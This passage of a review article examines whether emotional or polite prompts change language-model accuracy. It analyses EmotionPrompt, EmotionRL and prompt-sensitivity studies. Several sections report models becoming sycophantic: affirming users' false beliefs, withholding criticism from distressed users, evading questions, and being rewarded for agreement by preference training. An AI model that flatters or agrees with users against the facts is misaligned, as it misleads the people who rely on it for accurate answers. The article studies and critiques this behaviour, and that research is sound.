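| Very rude prompts | 4 points above very polite ones | worse in 27 of 36 comparisons, better in 5, equal in 4 |

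Much of the disagreement comes from what the statistical tests compare. Dobariya and Kumar ran the same 50 questions ten times in each tone and compared the sets of ten scores. If a model reliably gets two more questions right after an insult, its scores for the two tones will differ in nearly every run, and the result will be highly significant. That shows the difference is repeatable on those 50 questions, but not that an insult would help on another 50.

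Cai and colleagues averaged the ten runs for each question and then compared the questions with one another. Their margins of error therefore reflect how much the effect varies between questions, which matters when applying the result to new questions. Most of the margins included zero. Four of the 54 comparisons within single subjects were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about three, and the researchers did not correct for running so many tests. Several printed margins are not centred on the corresponding difference, so individual entries may contain errors.

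The significant results were all in philosophy and law. In philosophy, GPT-4o mini scored 3.1 points higher with neutral prompts than with very rude ones, but also 2.1 points higher than with very polite ones. The strongest evidence of a real effect is for Llama 4 Scout, whose accuracy was still about 1.9 points lower with rude prompts than with neutral ones when Cai and colleagues combined history, philosophy and law. Gemini showed no significant effect.

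The original finding also shrank when Dobariya and Kumar ran the 50 questions through ChatGPT-4o again in February 2026. Very polite prompts scored 82.2% and very rude ones 82.6%, so the gap fell from four points to 0.4. Neutral prompts, previously in the middle, came last with 80.4%. The advantage of rudeness in the first experiment looks like a peculiarity of a small set of questions and of the model as it was at the time. Mehta and colleagues report gains from politeness, but they measured judged quality, not accuracy, so their results don't settle the matter either.

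### Reasoning models and models from 2026

Many newer models work through a problem before answering, and this seems to make tone matter less. The evidence comes from two experiments with the same four models and 570 exam questions. In the first, Dobariya and Kumar asked for a single letter. In the second, Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, told the models to show their reasoning step by step before choosing. The table gives the gap between the best and worst of the seven tones, in percentage points.

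| Model | Single letter | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12.5 | 3.0 |

The two large effects nearly disappeared in the second experiment. GPT-5-nano, which had done so badly with threats in the first, scored 86.9% with a threat and 86.4% with the neutral prompt. Visible reasoning is a likely explanation, because a model that writes out the steps has more chances to correct a bad start. But Kumar and Dobariya also replaced the openings with new ones of similar length, and the new threat was to wipe the model's environment instead of destroying it, so some of the change may come from the new wording.

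The new openings also mix tone with instructions. The rude one includes an order to answer immediately without extra text, while the polite one includes a request to evaluate the question carefully. With the rude opening, Gemini 2.5 Flash had its lowest score, 87.7% compared with 90.1% for the neutral one, and wrote its shortest answers. A polite request to hurry might have had the same result.

Dokme and colleagues tested larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and one model from 2026, GPT-5.4. On GSM8K, emotional rewriting lowered o3 from 97.0% to 94.4%, GPT-5 from 96.5% to 94.9% and GPT-5.4 from 97.0% to 95.8%. GPT-5.4 scored 96.5% on padded but unemotional versions, 0.7 points higher than on the emotional ones. Dokme and colleagues describe GPT-5.4's drop from emotional rewriting as close to noise level.

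GPT-5.4 is the newest model in any of these accuracy studies, and OpenAI has since released others. None of the studies tests the more common case, a separate emotional sentence before an unchanged question, on a model released in 2026. The trend suggests the effect would be small, but that is an extrapolation.

### Whether easy tests hide an effect

People who believe that emotional cues improve answers can reply that these tests have a ceiling effect, meaning they leave little room for improvement. A model that answers 95% of GSM8K correctly can gain at most five percentage points, and the remaining problems may be too hard for it or have errors in the answer key.

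A test that is too easy can hide the effect of tone. Dobariya and Kumar found that GPT-5-nano scored between 99.2% and 99.6% in every tone on their 50 questions, and they took this as a sign that tone doesn't affect more advanced models. On the 570 harder questions, the same model's scores varied by 11 points, one of the largest effects in this literature.

A ceiling hides improvements much more than it hides damage, though, because a model at 95% can still fall a long way. The near absence of large drops in Zhao and colleagues' experiment is therefore informative even on easy questions. When a large effect did show up on harder questions, it was harmful. GPT-5-nano did best with neutral prompts, and flattery hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

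Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the Wharton School also used difficult academic tests. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, they threatened models or offered them tips and found no meaningful effect on overall performance. Threats and tips are only loosely related to encouragement or distress, but they appeal to high stakes, which is one of the ways EmotionPrompt is supposed to work. Because the tests were difficult, it is harder to attribute the lack of gains to easy questions.

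### Whether an average near zero hides opposite effects

A second reply is that average accuracy can hide many changed answers. If a sad sentence corrects five answers out of a hundred and makes five others wrong, accuracy stays the same even though ten answers have changed. Zhao and colleagues think this kind of cancellation explains many of their near-zero results.

Kumar and Dobariya compared rude and neutral prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found 25 questions that the model got wrong only with the rude prompt. Its overall accuracy was three percentage points lower with the rude prompt, a difference of about 17 of the 570 questions, so it must have got about eight others right only with the rude prompt.

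The same thing can happen to whole subjects. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average accuracy hardly varied with tone when it answered with a single letter, but Dobariya and Kumar found statistically significant effects in 39 of the 57 subjects. In the most sensitive ones, including law and formal logic, accuracy differed by 18 to 23 percentage points between the best and worst tones. Each subject had only ten questions, so this gap is about two questions, and the statistical significance again comes from repeating the same few questions.

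Opposite effects help users only if they can tell in advance which questions will benefit, and the Wharton team is pessimistic about this. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that politeness sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and that it was hard to know beforehand how it would affect a particular question. The team's later work on threats and tips found large swings on individual questions, again without a reliable way to predict them.

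### EmotionRL

Zhao and colleagues are more hopeful. They built EmotionRL, a small program that chooses one of the six emotions for each question, and they report that its choices work better than using the same emotion every time. It works as follows:

1. For each training question, the researchers try all six emotional sentences, one at a time, and record which of them lead the model to the right answer.
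2. A small neural network receives a numerical summary of the question's meaning and learns to give a higher probability to the emotions that worked.
3. For a new question, the network picks the emotion with the highest probability, and the model answers once with that sentence in front. The model itself is never retrained.

In the training targets, an emotion that led to a right answer gets about 2.7 times the weight of one that led to a wrong answer. If only sadness worked for a question, the network's target is 35% for sadness and 13% for each of the others. If all six emotions worked, or none did, the target is 17% for each, so the question gives no reason to prefer one emotion. This must be the usual case on GSM8K, because when a model scores about 95% with every emotion, all six must lead to right answers on at least 70% of the questions. The network can learn which emotion to prefer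 only from the remaining minority.

Zhao and colleagues tested EmotionRL on five of the six collections, leaving out BIG-Bench Hard because it has no standard set of training questions. EmotionRL matched or beat the average of the six fixed emotions on all five. They call this the clearest evidence that the variation between questions is more than noise, and conclude that emotion carries a weak signal that a program can use.

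In their favour, the network made its choices on questions it had not seen in training, so it couldn't succeed just by memorising which sentence worked for which question. But the average of six emotions is easy to beat. Suppose a model scores 82% without emotion, 83% with happiness and 80% with each of the other five. The average with emotion is 80.5%. A program that always picks happiness beats that average by 2.5 points and the plain prompt by one point without learning anything about individual questions.

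EmotionRL also can't leave the prompt unchanged. It must add one of the six emotional sentences even where all of them are useless or harmful, and part of its advantage may come from avoiding the worst ones. This could easily happen on OpenBookQA, where fixed emotional sentences tended to reduce accuracy slightly. Zhao and colleagues also report gains over the plain prompt, but they show the size of those gains only in a chart.

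Several controls would help to separate a real signal from chance:

- **The best fixed emotion.** The researchers would choose one emotion on the training questions and use it for the whole test. EmotionRL would have to beat it to show that choosing separately for each question is worthwhile.
- **Shuffled training results.** They would swap the records of success between questions at random, retrain the network many times and see how large a gain appears when there is no link between a question's meaning and the emotion that suits it.
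- **Neutral sentences.** They would train the same kind of network to choose among six unemotional sentences of similar length. If it gained as much, the benefit would come from prompt sensitivity and not from emotion.
- **A seventh choice.** With "no emotion" available, the network could leave the prompt alone, and the researchers could see how often it did.

Zhao and colleagues report none of these controls. Choosing an emotion at random for each question would also be a useful check, but on average it would score the same as the six fixed emotions, so it would mainly show how much the result varies by chance. EmotionRL's gains might come from a link between feelings and particular questions, from one or two sentences that do less harm than the rest, or simply from trying different wordings.

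## The case that emotional cues make the model more agreeable

A school mathematics problem usually includes no view from the user for the model to agree with. The same is true of most of the accuracy tests described so far, so they could easily miss a change in agreeableness. People who think emotional cues mainly make a model more agreeable expect the effect to appear when the user has already guessed the answer, holds a strong opinion, or hopes to hear that they behaved well. In those cases, a model that responds kindly to an upset or affectionate user may endorse the user's mistake.

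### How preference training could reward agreement

The raters in preference training can't judge every answer the model writes, so developers use their choices between pairs of answers to build a reward model, a second program that gives each answer a score. If r(A) is the score of answer A, the usual formula for the probability that raters prefer A to B is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

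This is the logistic function of r(A) minus r(B). Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Software adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible. Any trait that reliably helps an answer win comparisons raises r, including accuracy, agreement or length.

In the jacket question, the correct answer is £100 and the user guessed £96. Suppose raters choose a correct answer over a wrong one 75% of the time when neither refers to the user's guess. The formula then gives the correct answer a lead of 1.10. Suppose also that raters choose the answer that agrees more with the user 60% of the time when both are equally accurate, which gives that answer a lead of 0.41. If these values simply add up, "It was £100, not £96" leads "Yes, £96" by 0.69, and raters should prefer it 67% of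 the time.

Now suppose the user sounds upset. Raters may feel that contradicting this person is unkind, and choose the more agreeable of two equally accurate answers 80% of the time. Agreement then adds 1.39 to the score, more than correctness does, so the agreeable wrong answer scores higher. The reward model can learn to score answers to upset users differently because its input includes the prompt as well as the answer.

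Developers then train the language model towards high-scoring answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of this training, which multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr) and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Here r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. In the table, the model can give only these two answers, and before preference training it said "Yes, £96" 20% of the time.

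| | Neutral user | Upset user |
|---|---|---|
| Value of being correct | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Value of agreeing | 0.41 | 1.39 |
| Chance that raters prefer the correct answer | 67% | 43% |
| "Yes, £96" after gentle training (β = 1) | 11% | 25% |
| "Yes, £96" after strong training (β = 5) | under 1% | 51% |

With these invented numbers, the same training almost removes the mistake for neutral users but makes it much more common for upset ones. Shapira and colleagues also show that training has little to amplify when the model is already sure of its answer. If the model had said "Yes, £96" only 0.1% of the time before training, strong training would raise this to 0.4% for upset users. The explanation therefore predicts that agreement will increase on questions the model is unsure about, but hardly at all on easy sums.

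Some evidence suggests that raters like agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues documented sycophancy in several commercial assistants. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), they also analysed existing comparisons by human raters and found that answers matching the user's views were more likely to win. In their own experiments, Shapira and colleagues often found reward models that scored agreement above correction. But their theory deals with users' beliefs, not their moods. Extending it to emotional cues requires assuming that raters reward agreement more when the user sounds upset.

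A model can be very sycophantic without any emotion in the prompt. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), a plainly stated opinion led models to agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%). An experiment on emotional cues therefore has to show that adding them produces more agreement than the opinion alone.

### Five models trained to be warmer

The best-known evidence comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (*Nature*, April 2026). They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies from 1,617 conversations with people in a warmer style without changing the content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o.

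Each original model and its warm version answered 500 questions from each of three collections: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medicine). A further 125 questions tested whether the models would promote conspiracy theories and other disinformation. GPT-4o marked the free-text answers, and people checked a sample.

The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task. Warm training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points, and the range of 10 to 30 points given in the abstract describes the worse cases. The earlier preprint, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, gives results for each model. Averaged over the four tasks, the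 error rate rose by 0.25 points for Llama-8B on plain questions, 15.1 for Mistral-Small on the same questions, and 27.5 for Qwen-32B when the user was sad and stated a false belief.

Some of the wrong answers sound eager to please. When asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the warm Mistral-Small apologised for an earlier mix-up, thanked the user for a correction the user had never made, and named John Swinney, who was actually the successor. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives another example, in which a warm model encouraged the myth that coughing can help during a heart attack.

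Ibrahim and colleagues then added personal statements and false beliefs to the questions. Emotional statements widened the gap in error rates between the warm and original models from 7.43 to 8.87 points. Sadness widened it most, to 11.9 points, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. When the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap was 12.1 points when the user expressed both an emotion and a false belief, compared with a plain average of 6.8 when the user expressed neither. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief.

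To check whether the training process itself had raised the error rates, the researchers also trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates changed by anywhere from a 3 percentage point rise to a 13 point fall. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of the test conditions.

Warm models also scored about as well as the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did. A developer who ran only these standard tests could therefore miss the problem.

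However, the average increase of 7.43 points came from plain questions, where the user expressed no feeling and suggested no answer, so much of the damage isn't sycophancy. Warm training seems to have made the models less accurate about facts in general, and the effect was worse when the user stated a false belief.

### What sadness did without warm training

The 11.9-point gap is between two models that received the same sad message, so it doesn't show how telling a chatbot that you are sad changes its accuracy. Measuring that effect requires comparing the original model with and without the message, which the preprint's figures allow. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after the researchers added a statement such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately."

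| Model | Original, no guess | Original, false guess | Warm, no guess | Warm, false guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | +0.4 | −0.3 | −12.4 | −10.1 |
| Mistral-Small | −1.3 | −1.1 | +4.6 | −1.7 |
| Qwen-32B | −1.1 | −2.1 | −12.3 | −16.4 |
| Llama-70B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −6.6 | −5.5 |
| GPT-4o | −1.2 | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.4 |

A user's false guess lowered the original models' accuracy by 4.9 points on average when the user expressed no emotion and by 5.0 points when the user was sad, so by this measure sadness made them no more sycophantic. The large losses in accuracy were all in three of the warm models, while the warm GPT-4o and Mistral-Small were slightly more accurate with a sad user who made no guess.

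Friendlier messages had a slightly larger effect. When the user also made a false guess, expressions of happiness lowered the original models' accuracy by 1.6 points on average, and expressions of closeness, such as telling the model that it knows who the user really is, lowered it by 2.2. Accuracy fell for all five models. Without a false guess, the same two kinds of message still lowered accuracy by 0.7 and 0.9 points, so only about one point of each drop comes from extra agreement with the user.

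The results for high-stakes statements are harder to reconcile with the view that emotional cues improve answers. Statements such as "This is critical for my career" lowered accuracy in all five original models, by 1.1 to 5.7 points, even when the user made no guess. Saying that the question was unimportant raised accuracy slightly in all five. The high-stakes statements resemble EmotionPrompt's best-known sentence, but several also say that the user has already acted on the information. This may push the model to confirm what the user has done, which a plain request for careful work would not do.

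### Whether warmth caused the errors

Even the warm models' errors may not all be due to warmth. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) point out that Ibrahim and colleagues did not train a version on the ChatGPT replies in their original tone. Shi's team built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same public source and trained three small models on it, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites.

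Training on the original replies lowered accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones. A small DeepSeek model's score on GSM8K fell from 82% to 55% with the original replies and to 59% with the warm ones. Llama-8B's score on TruthfulQA fell from 74% to 65% with either set. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is a mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual questions, and that warmth plays a smaller part.

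Their sycophancy results point the same way but are much less informative, because the models gave the non-sycophantic answer only about 4% to 6% of the time before any training and could hardly become more sycophantic. Their mathematics scores are also puzzling, since the untrained Llama-8B scored 39% on GSM8K here but 77% in the preprint by Ibrahim and colleagues. Some of the measured changes may therefore reflect how the model presented its work.

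The cold models' results partly answer Shi and colleagues, since they show that training on such conversations need not cause harm. But GPT-4o rewrote the cold replies too, and making them concise may have made them better training examples. A fair comparison would train the same large models, with the same settings, on the original, warm and cold replies. Until someone does this, it is safer to say only that warm training can make a model less accurate, without attributing all 7.43 points to warmth.

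A developer can also ask for warmth in the system prompt instead of retraining the model. When Ibrahim and colleagues did this, the losses were smaller and less consistent. The preprint gives figures for two models with the warm system prompt. On plain questions, Llama-70B improved from 78.1% to 82.5%, while Qwen-32B fell from 82.6% to 78.5%. When the user made a false guess, Llama-70B hardly changed, but Qwen-32B fell from 78.8% to 69.5%. Shi and colleagues also found mixed results. Their copy of the warm prompt lowered GPT-4o mini's score on TriviaQA from 73.2% to 62.0% but raised Llama-8B's score in mathematics from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the long prompt also encouraged the model to write out its reasoning.

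A user who types "I'm sad" or "thank you so much" hasn't changed the model or instructed it to act like a close friend, so experiments on warm models can't show how much those words affect its answers. Experiments that keep the model and its instructions the same and vary only the emotional cue are more relevant.

### Joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity

Patel and colleagues ran such an experiment with GPT-4o mini. They wrote 17 emotional sentences, rated each for intensity from 1 to 10, and had the model generate 415 more from these examples. In a typical encouragement, the user tells the model that it has a very large chance of solving the problem.

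The effects on accuracy were tiny. Encouragement written by people raised accuracy the most, from 91% to 93%, and joy written by people raised it to 92.6%. Anger lowered it by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and insecurity changed almost nothing. The neutral prompts used for comparison scored from 89% to 93%, a larger spread than any effect of emotion.

The sycophancy test had GPT-4o mini give feedback on arguments, mathematics solutions and poems, with and without an emotional sentence in the prompt. The same model then judged which feedback was more positive. A score of 0.5 means no difference, and a higher score means the feedback from the emotional prompt was judged more positive more often.

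| | Arguments | Mathematics | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, written by people | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Joy, written by the model | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Encouragement, written by people | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Encouragement, written by the model | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Anger, written by people | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Anger, written by the model | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Insecurity, written by people | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
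| Insecurity, written by the model | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

Patel and colleagues conclude that positive emotions increase sycophancy. This holds for sentences written by GPT-4o mini, but encouragement written by people made the feedback on mathematics and poems less positive. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the sentences, responded to them and judged the responses, so it may simply have matched its own cheerful style. The researchers acknowledge this circularity.

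Patel and colleagues adapted a 2023 test in which the user says they like or dislike a poem, which gives the model an opinion to echo. They replaced those statements with emotional sentences that contain no opinion of the poem. More positive feedback could be flattery, but the experiment didn't measure how good the poems were, so it can't show that the praise was undeserved.

### Advice and opinions

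A model can agree with the user more easily on questions about people's conduct than on questions with an answer key. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested seven unmodified models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used 200 Reddit posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 400 that express unpopular opinions.

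The method doesn't need a correct answer. The model first evaluates the post as the story of an unnamed narrator, and the researchers take its majority verdict over five wordings of the request. It then receives the same post as a message from the user. If it criticises the narrator but not the user, it has held back. In one post, a juror recognises the defendant as someone who was a jerk to them in college, says nothing and pushes for a conviction. A model called this highly unethical when the juror was the narrator, but was much gentler when the juror was the user.

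Even with no emotion mentioned, the models withheld between 27.7% (Claude) and 46.3% (Llama) of their criticisms. The researchers then added a note to the system prompt saying how the user had recently been feeling. The note raised the share of withheld criticism by an average of 12.9 percentage points for loneliness, 10.3 for distress and 7.8 for joy. Gemini's share rose the most, by 17 to 25 points. Claude's changed little in response to the note, but its share rose by 16 points when the user had described their distress in an earlier message.

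On the opinion posts, the models often avoided the issue instead of agreeing, which Li, Menon and colleagues call evasive sycophancy. When GPT-4o had disagreed with an opinion in its independent evaluation, a note that the user was angry made it 63 percentage points more likely to take no position. That figure comes from only about 38 posts, but Gemini and GPT-5 also became more evasive.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a user's feelings can change what an ordinary model will say, but it has two weaknesses. First, the experiment didn't include a neutral note, such as one saying the user had recently been gardening, so some of the increase may come from adding any personal detail. The 7.8-point increase for joy makes this plausible. The 5-point difference between loneliness and joy is better evidence that the particular emotion matters. Second, the model was directly asked to evaluate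 the narrator, but it wasn't asked to evaluate users who told their own story. Someone who shares a painful story without asking for a verdict may not want one, so a reply that leaves it out isn't necessarily sycophantic.

Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, avoid the second problem in two of their three tests by requiring a verdict every time. They gave nine open models the same situations in eight versions, including separate versions in which the user expresses distress, sounds confident or asks for reassurance. Distress and requests for reassurance often increased sycophancy compared with a neutral version, and an instruction to judge independently tended to reduce it. Most versions add a single line from the user, so the differences between them are unlikely to come only from the extra text.

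Shi and colleagues found a slight effect in the opposite direction when they wrapped 1,664 questions in sad, angry, happy or desperate statements. The untrained Llama-8B resisted the user's view in 7.9% of cases with these statements and 6.0% without them. For the DeepSeek model, the figures were 7.5% and 7.0%. Both models were also more honest on a test of whether they contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Shi and colleagues suggest that emotion can make a model more careful, but the evidence is weak because the differences in resistance were only about 0.5 to 2 percentage points and both models were so sycophantic.

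The disagreement probably depends on what the user wants from the model. The Reddit posts are about the user's own conduct, so criticism would hurt. A sad remark before a trivia question gives much less reason to soften the answer. Experiments on patterns of emotion inside a model could help explain the mechanism, but they don't show how often ordinary messages trigger it.

### Kindness without agreement

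A warm reply isn't necessarily sycophantic. Huang and colleagues hold that a model may adapt its tone to the user's emotional state, but its judgement should change only if the facts do.

The distressed jacket buyer could get any of these replies:

- **Warm and correct:** "I'm sorry today has been so rough. The full price was £100. It's an easy one to mix up, because the 20% comes off the original price."
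- **Sycophantic:** "I'm sorry today has been so rough. You're right, it was £96."
- **Evasive:** "I'm sorry today has been so rough. Discounts can be really confusing, and it's great that you're working through it."

All three replies are kind, so a rater who scored only tone might not tell them apart. The evasive reply contains no false statement, so a test that counts only agreement with the wrong guess would also miss it.

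Shi and colleagues tried to train models to be kind without agreeing. They used 4,803 examples whose tone depended on the task: direct for mathematics, firm for false beliefs, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Llama-8B's rate of non-sycophantic answers rose from 3.7% to 9.6%, but did not change when every reply was warm. Qwen and DeepSeek improved by about one percentage point each. All three models still gave the sycophantic answer at least 90% of the time.

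Telling GPT-4o mini to be warm about feelings and direct about facts kept its mathematics score within about a point of the baseline and produced its best TriviaQA score, whereas asking for warmth everywhere had lowered its TriviaQA score by 11 points. But none of the instructions stopped the model from being sycophantic, and even with the best one it sided with the user 89% of the time.

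## Whether the gains exceed those of any rewording

Language models' answers tend to change with any rewording of the prompt, a tendency called prompt sensitivity, so the gains from emotional cues have to exceed those from other rewordings. If a neutral sentence of the same length would have produced the same gain as an encouraging one, the gain is little evidence that the encouragement mattered.

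### How much small changes matter

In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) made trivial additions to prompts for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Llama 2, both now outdated. The 11 tasks, which included spotting sarcasm and judging grammar, had 11,000 items in all. Adding a single space at the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's answers, but its accuracy changed by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points because the changes largely cancelled out. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the other additions.

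| Addition to the prompt | ChatGPT | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 65.0 | 41.8 |
| "Hello!" at the start | 78.0 | 64.2 | 43.8 |
| "Howdy!" at the start | 78.0 | 62.6 | 39.7 |
| "Thank you" at the end | 78.0 | 64.4 | 43.1 |
| Refusal to tip | 78.0 | 63.1 | 35.3 |
| Promise of a $10 tip | 78.3 | 61.0 | 52.6 |
| Promise of a $1,000 tip | 78.1 | 56.9 | 47.8 |

"Hello!" and "Howdy!" mean the same thing, yet the smallest Llama scored 4.1 points higher with one than with the other. The same model gained 11 points when offered a $10 tip, while the largest Llama lost four. EmotionPrompt tested a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, among other models. Gains of a few points on models of that size and age are therefore weak evidence that the emotion in a sentence affects performance.

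In *To “Howdy,” or Not to “Howdy,” That Is the Question*, an article from the researchers' university, Cohen (2024) asks whether “howdy” affects accuracy and answers “Yes!” It lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 0.6 points. Salinas suggests in the article that greetings are common on question-and-answer sites such as Quora, so a greeting may make the model more likely to answer as people do there. He and Morstatter also found that answers changed somewhat more often on items that human annotators disagreed about, but this explained only part of the pattern.

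The Wharton team's report on politeness shows that the effect can be much larger on a single question. Meincke and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 graduate-level science questions, 100 times each, beginning either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question." With "please", GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often on one question and 63 points less often on another. Over all 198 questions, these differences nearly cancelled out. The only significant overall difference was for GPT-4o mini: the share of questions it got right in a majority of runs was about six percentage points higher with "please". That difference would no longer be significant after correcting for the report's 36 comparisons between prompts.

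Removing a line about the answer's format from the standard prompt affected accuracy more than switching between polite and commanding wording. Without the line, the share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly all 100 times fell by 8.6 points, and GPT-4o mini's share fell by 12.1. By the same measure, "please" and "I order you" scored the same for GPT-4o and differed by 1.5 points for GPT-4o mini.

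Newer models may be less sensitive to wording, though this depends on how developers build and train them. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models and found less sensitivity in larger models, in models with further training on example answers, and when the prompt included worked examples. The last finding gives defenders of EmotionPrompt a reasonable argument. If its gains were only prompt sensitivity, they should have shrunk with five examples in the prompt, but the average gain grew from a third of a point to two points.

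### When the scoring causes the difference

Some prompt sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. In many multiple-choice tests, the software compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options and counts the most probable one as the answer, instead of scoring a written reply. A new template can shift these probabilities toward a wrong option even if the model would have written the right answer in its own words.

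*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with twelve wordings of the same instructions. With the probability method, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of school science questions had a standard deviation (the typical distance of scores from their average) of 28 percentage points across the twelve wordings. When a second model read Gemma's full replies and compared them with the answer key, the standard deviation fell to half a point. On mathematics problems, ordinary software graded answers as well as the second model did, provided it could recognise different ways of writing the same expression.

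People who checked a sample of the replies largely agreed with the judge, but also found that wording still affected the answers to individual questions. For 73% of the sampled questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong across the twelve wordings. On the hardest science questions, the figure was only 52%. So Hua and colleagues have good evidence that average scores are more stable than earlier work suggested, but weaker evidence that the wording of a particular question doesn't matter.

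On the school science test, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the standard deviation was about 0.4 to 1.1 points for all seven models. Two neutral wordings can therefore easily differ by a point even with good scoring. That difference is about three times EmotionPrompt's average effect without worked examples.

The scoring method could also make an emotional cue appear to help. If "You'd better be sure" makes a model reply with only the answer instead of a rambling paragraph, software that checks for an exact match will mark more replies correct, even though the answers are no more accurate. Differences in answer format might also help explain why Llama 2's scores differed so much between the EmotionPrompt and NegativePrompt experiments.

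### Picking the best of eleven

Suppose a researcher tests eleven equally good sentences. Their scores will still differ by chance. If the chance errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will on average be 1.59 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the "best" sentence will therefore look about 3.2 points better than the average one by chance alone.

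EmotionPrompt's eleven stimuli show a very similar gap. On Instruction Induction without worked examples, the best stimulus scores 3.26 points above the average stimulus and 3.59 above the original prompts. Adding an average stimulus therefore accounts for only 0.33 points of the gain, and the rest comes from choosing the best one after scoring.

That match doesn't prove that the gap is luck, because some stimuli may really work better than others. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for separating the two, in a study of software that repeatedly picks the best of several changes to itself. If the errors in the comparison score average out to zero, the chosen candidate's measured gain exceeds its true gain on average by:

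(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, κ is 1.59 for eleven candidates, and h² is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from real differences. For EmotionPrompt, σ × κ is about 3.26 points. That whole gap is noise if none of the variance comes from real differences, and half of it is noise if half of the variance does.

Li and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, so h² is unknown, but it can be estimated roughly because most of the 24 tasks have 100 questions. At an accuracy of about 50%, random error would be about five points in one task's score and about one point in the average of 24 tasks. On that estimate, luck explains somewhat less than one point of the 3.26-point gap, which is too little to dismiss the whole gap as noise.

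However, real differences between stimuli don't show that emotion causes them. Li and colleagues tested eleven emotional prompts against one original prompt. Eleven neutral sentences would also produce different results, as "Hello!" and "Howdy!" did, and the best of them would beat the original prompt too.

### EmotionPrompt's headline figures

Li and colleagues don't explain how they calculated their relative improvements of 8.00% and 115%, but simple arithmetic on their table reproduces both numbers. The table below compares the avg and max rows from their table with the results for the matching prompts without an emotional stimulus. Automatic Prompt Engineer generated the "program-written" prompts.

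| Test and prompts | No stimulus | Avg | Max | Relative gain, avg | Relative gain, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, human-written | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 | 0.6% | 6.95% |
| Instruction Induction, program-written | 48.75 | 48.84 | 52.35 | 0.2% | 7.38% |
| Instruction Induction with examples, human-written | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 | 4.3% | 9.23% |
| Instruction Induction with examples, program-written | 46.68 | 48.41 | 50.62 | 3.7% | 8.44% |
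| BIG-Bench, human-written | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 | 4.4% | 17.3% |
| BIG-Bench, program-written | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 | 117.6% | 212.6% |

The four max gains on Instruction Induction average 8.00%, and the two on BIG-Bench average 115%. The same calculation with the avg rows gives about 2.2% and 61%.

Nearly all of the 61% gain comes from the last row, where the starting score was only 2.39, barely better than random guessing, so a rise of 2.81 points more than doubles it. The program-written prompts did poorly on BIG-Bench. Even with the best emotional stimulus, they scored only 7.47, well below the 10.16 that human-written prompts scored with no stimulus. Starting with a better prompt would have improved results on these tasks more than adding an emotional stimulus did.

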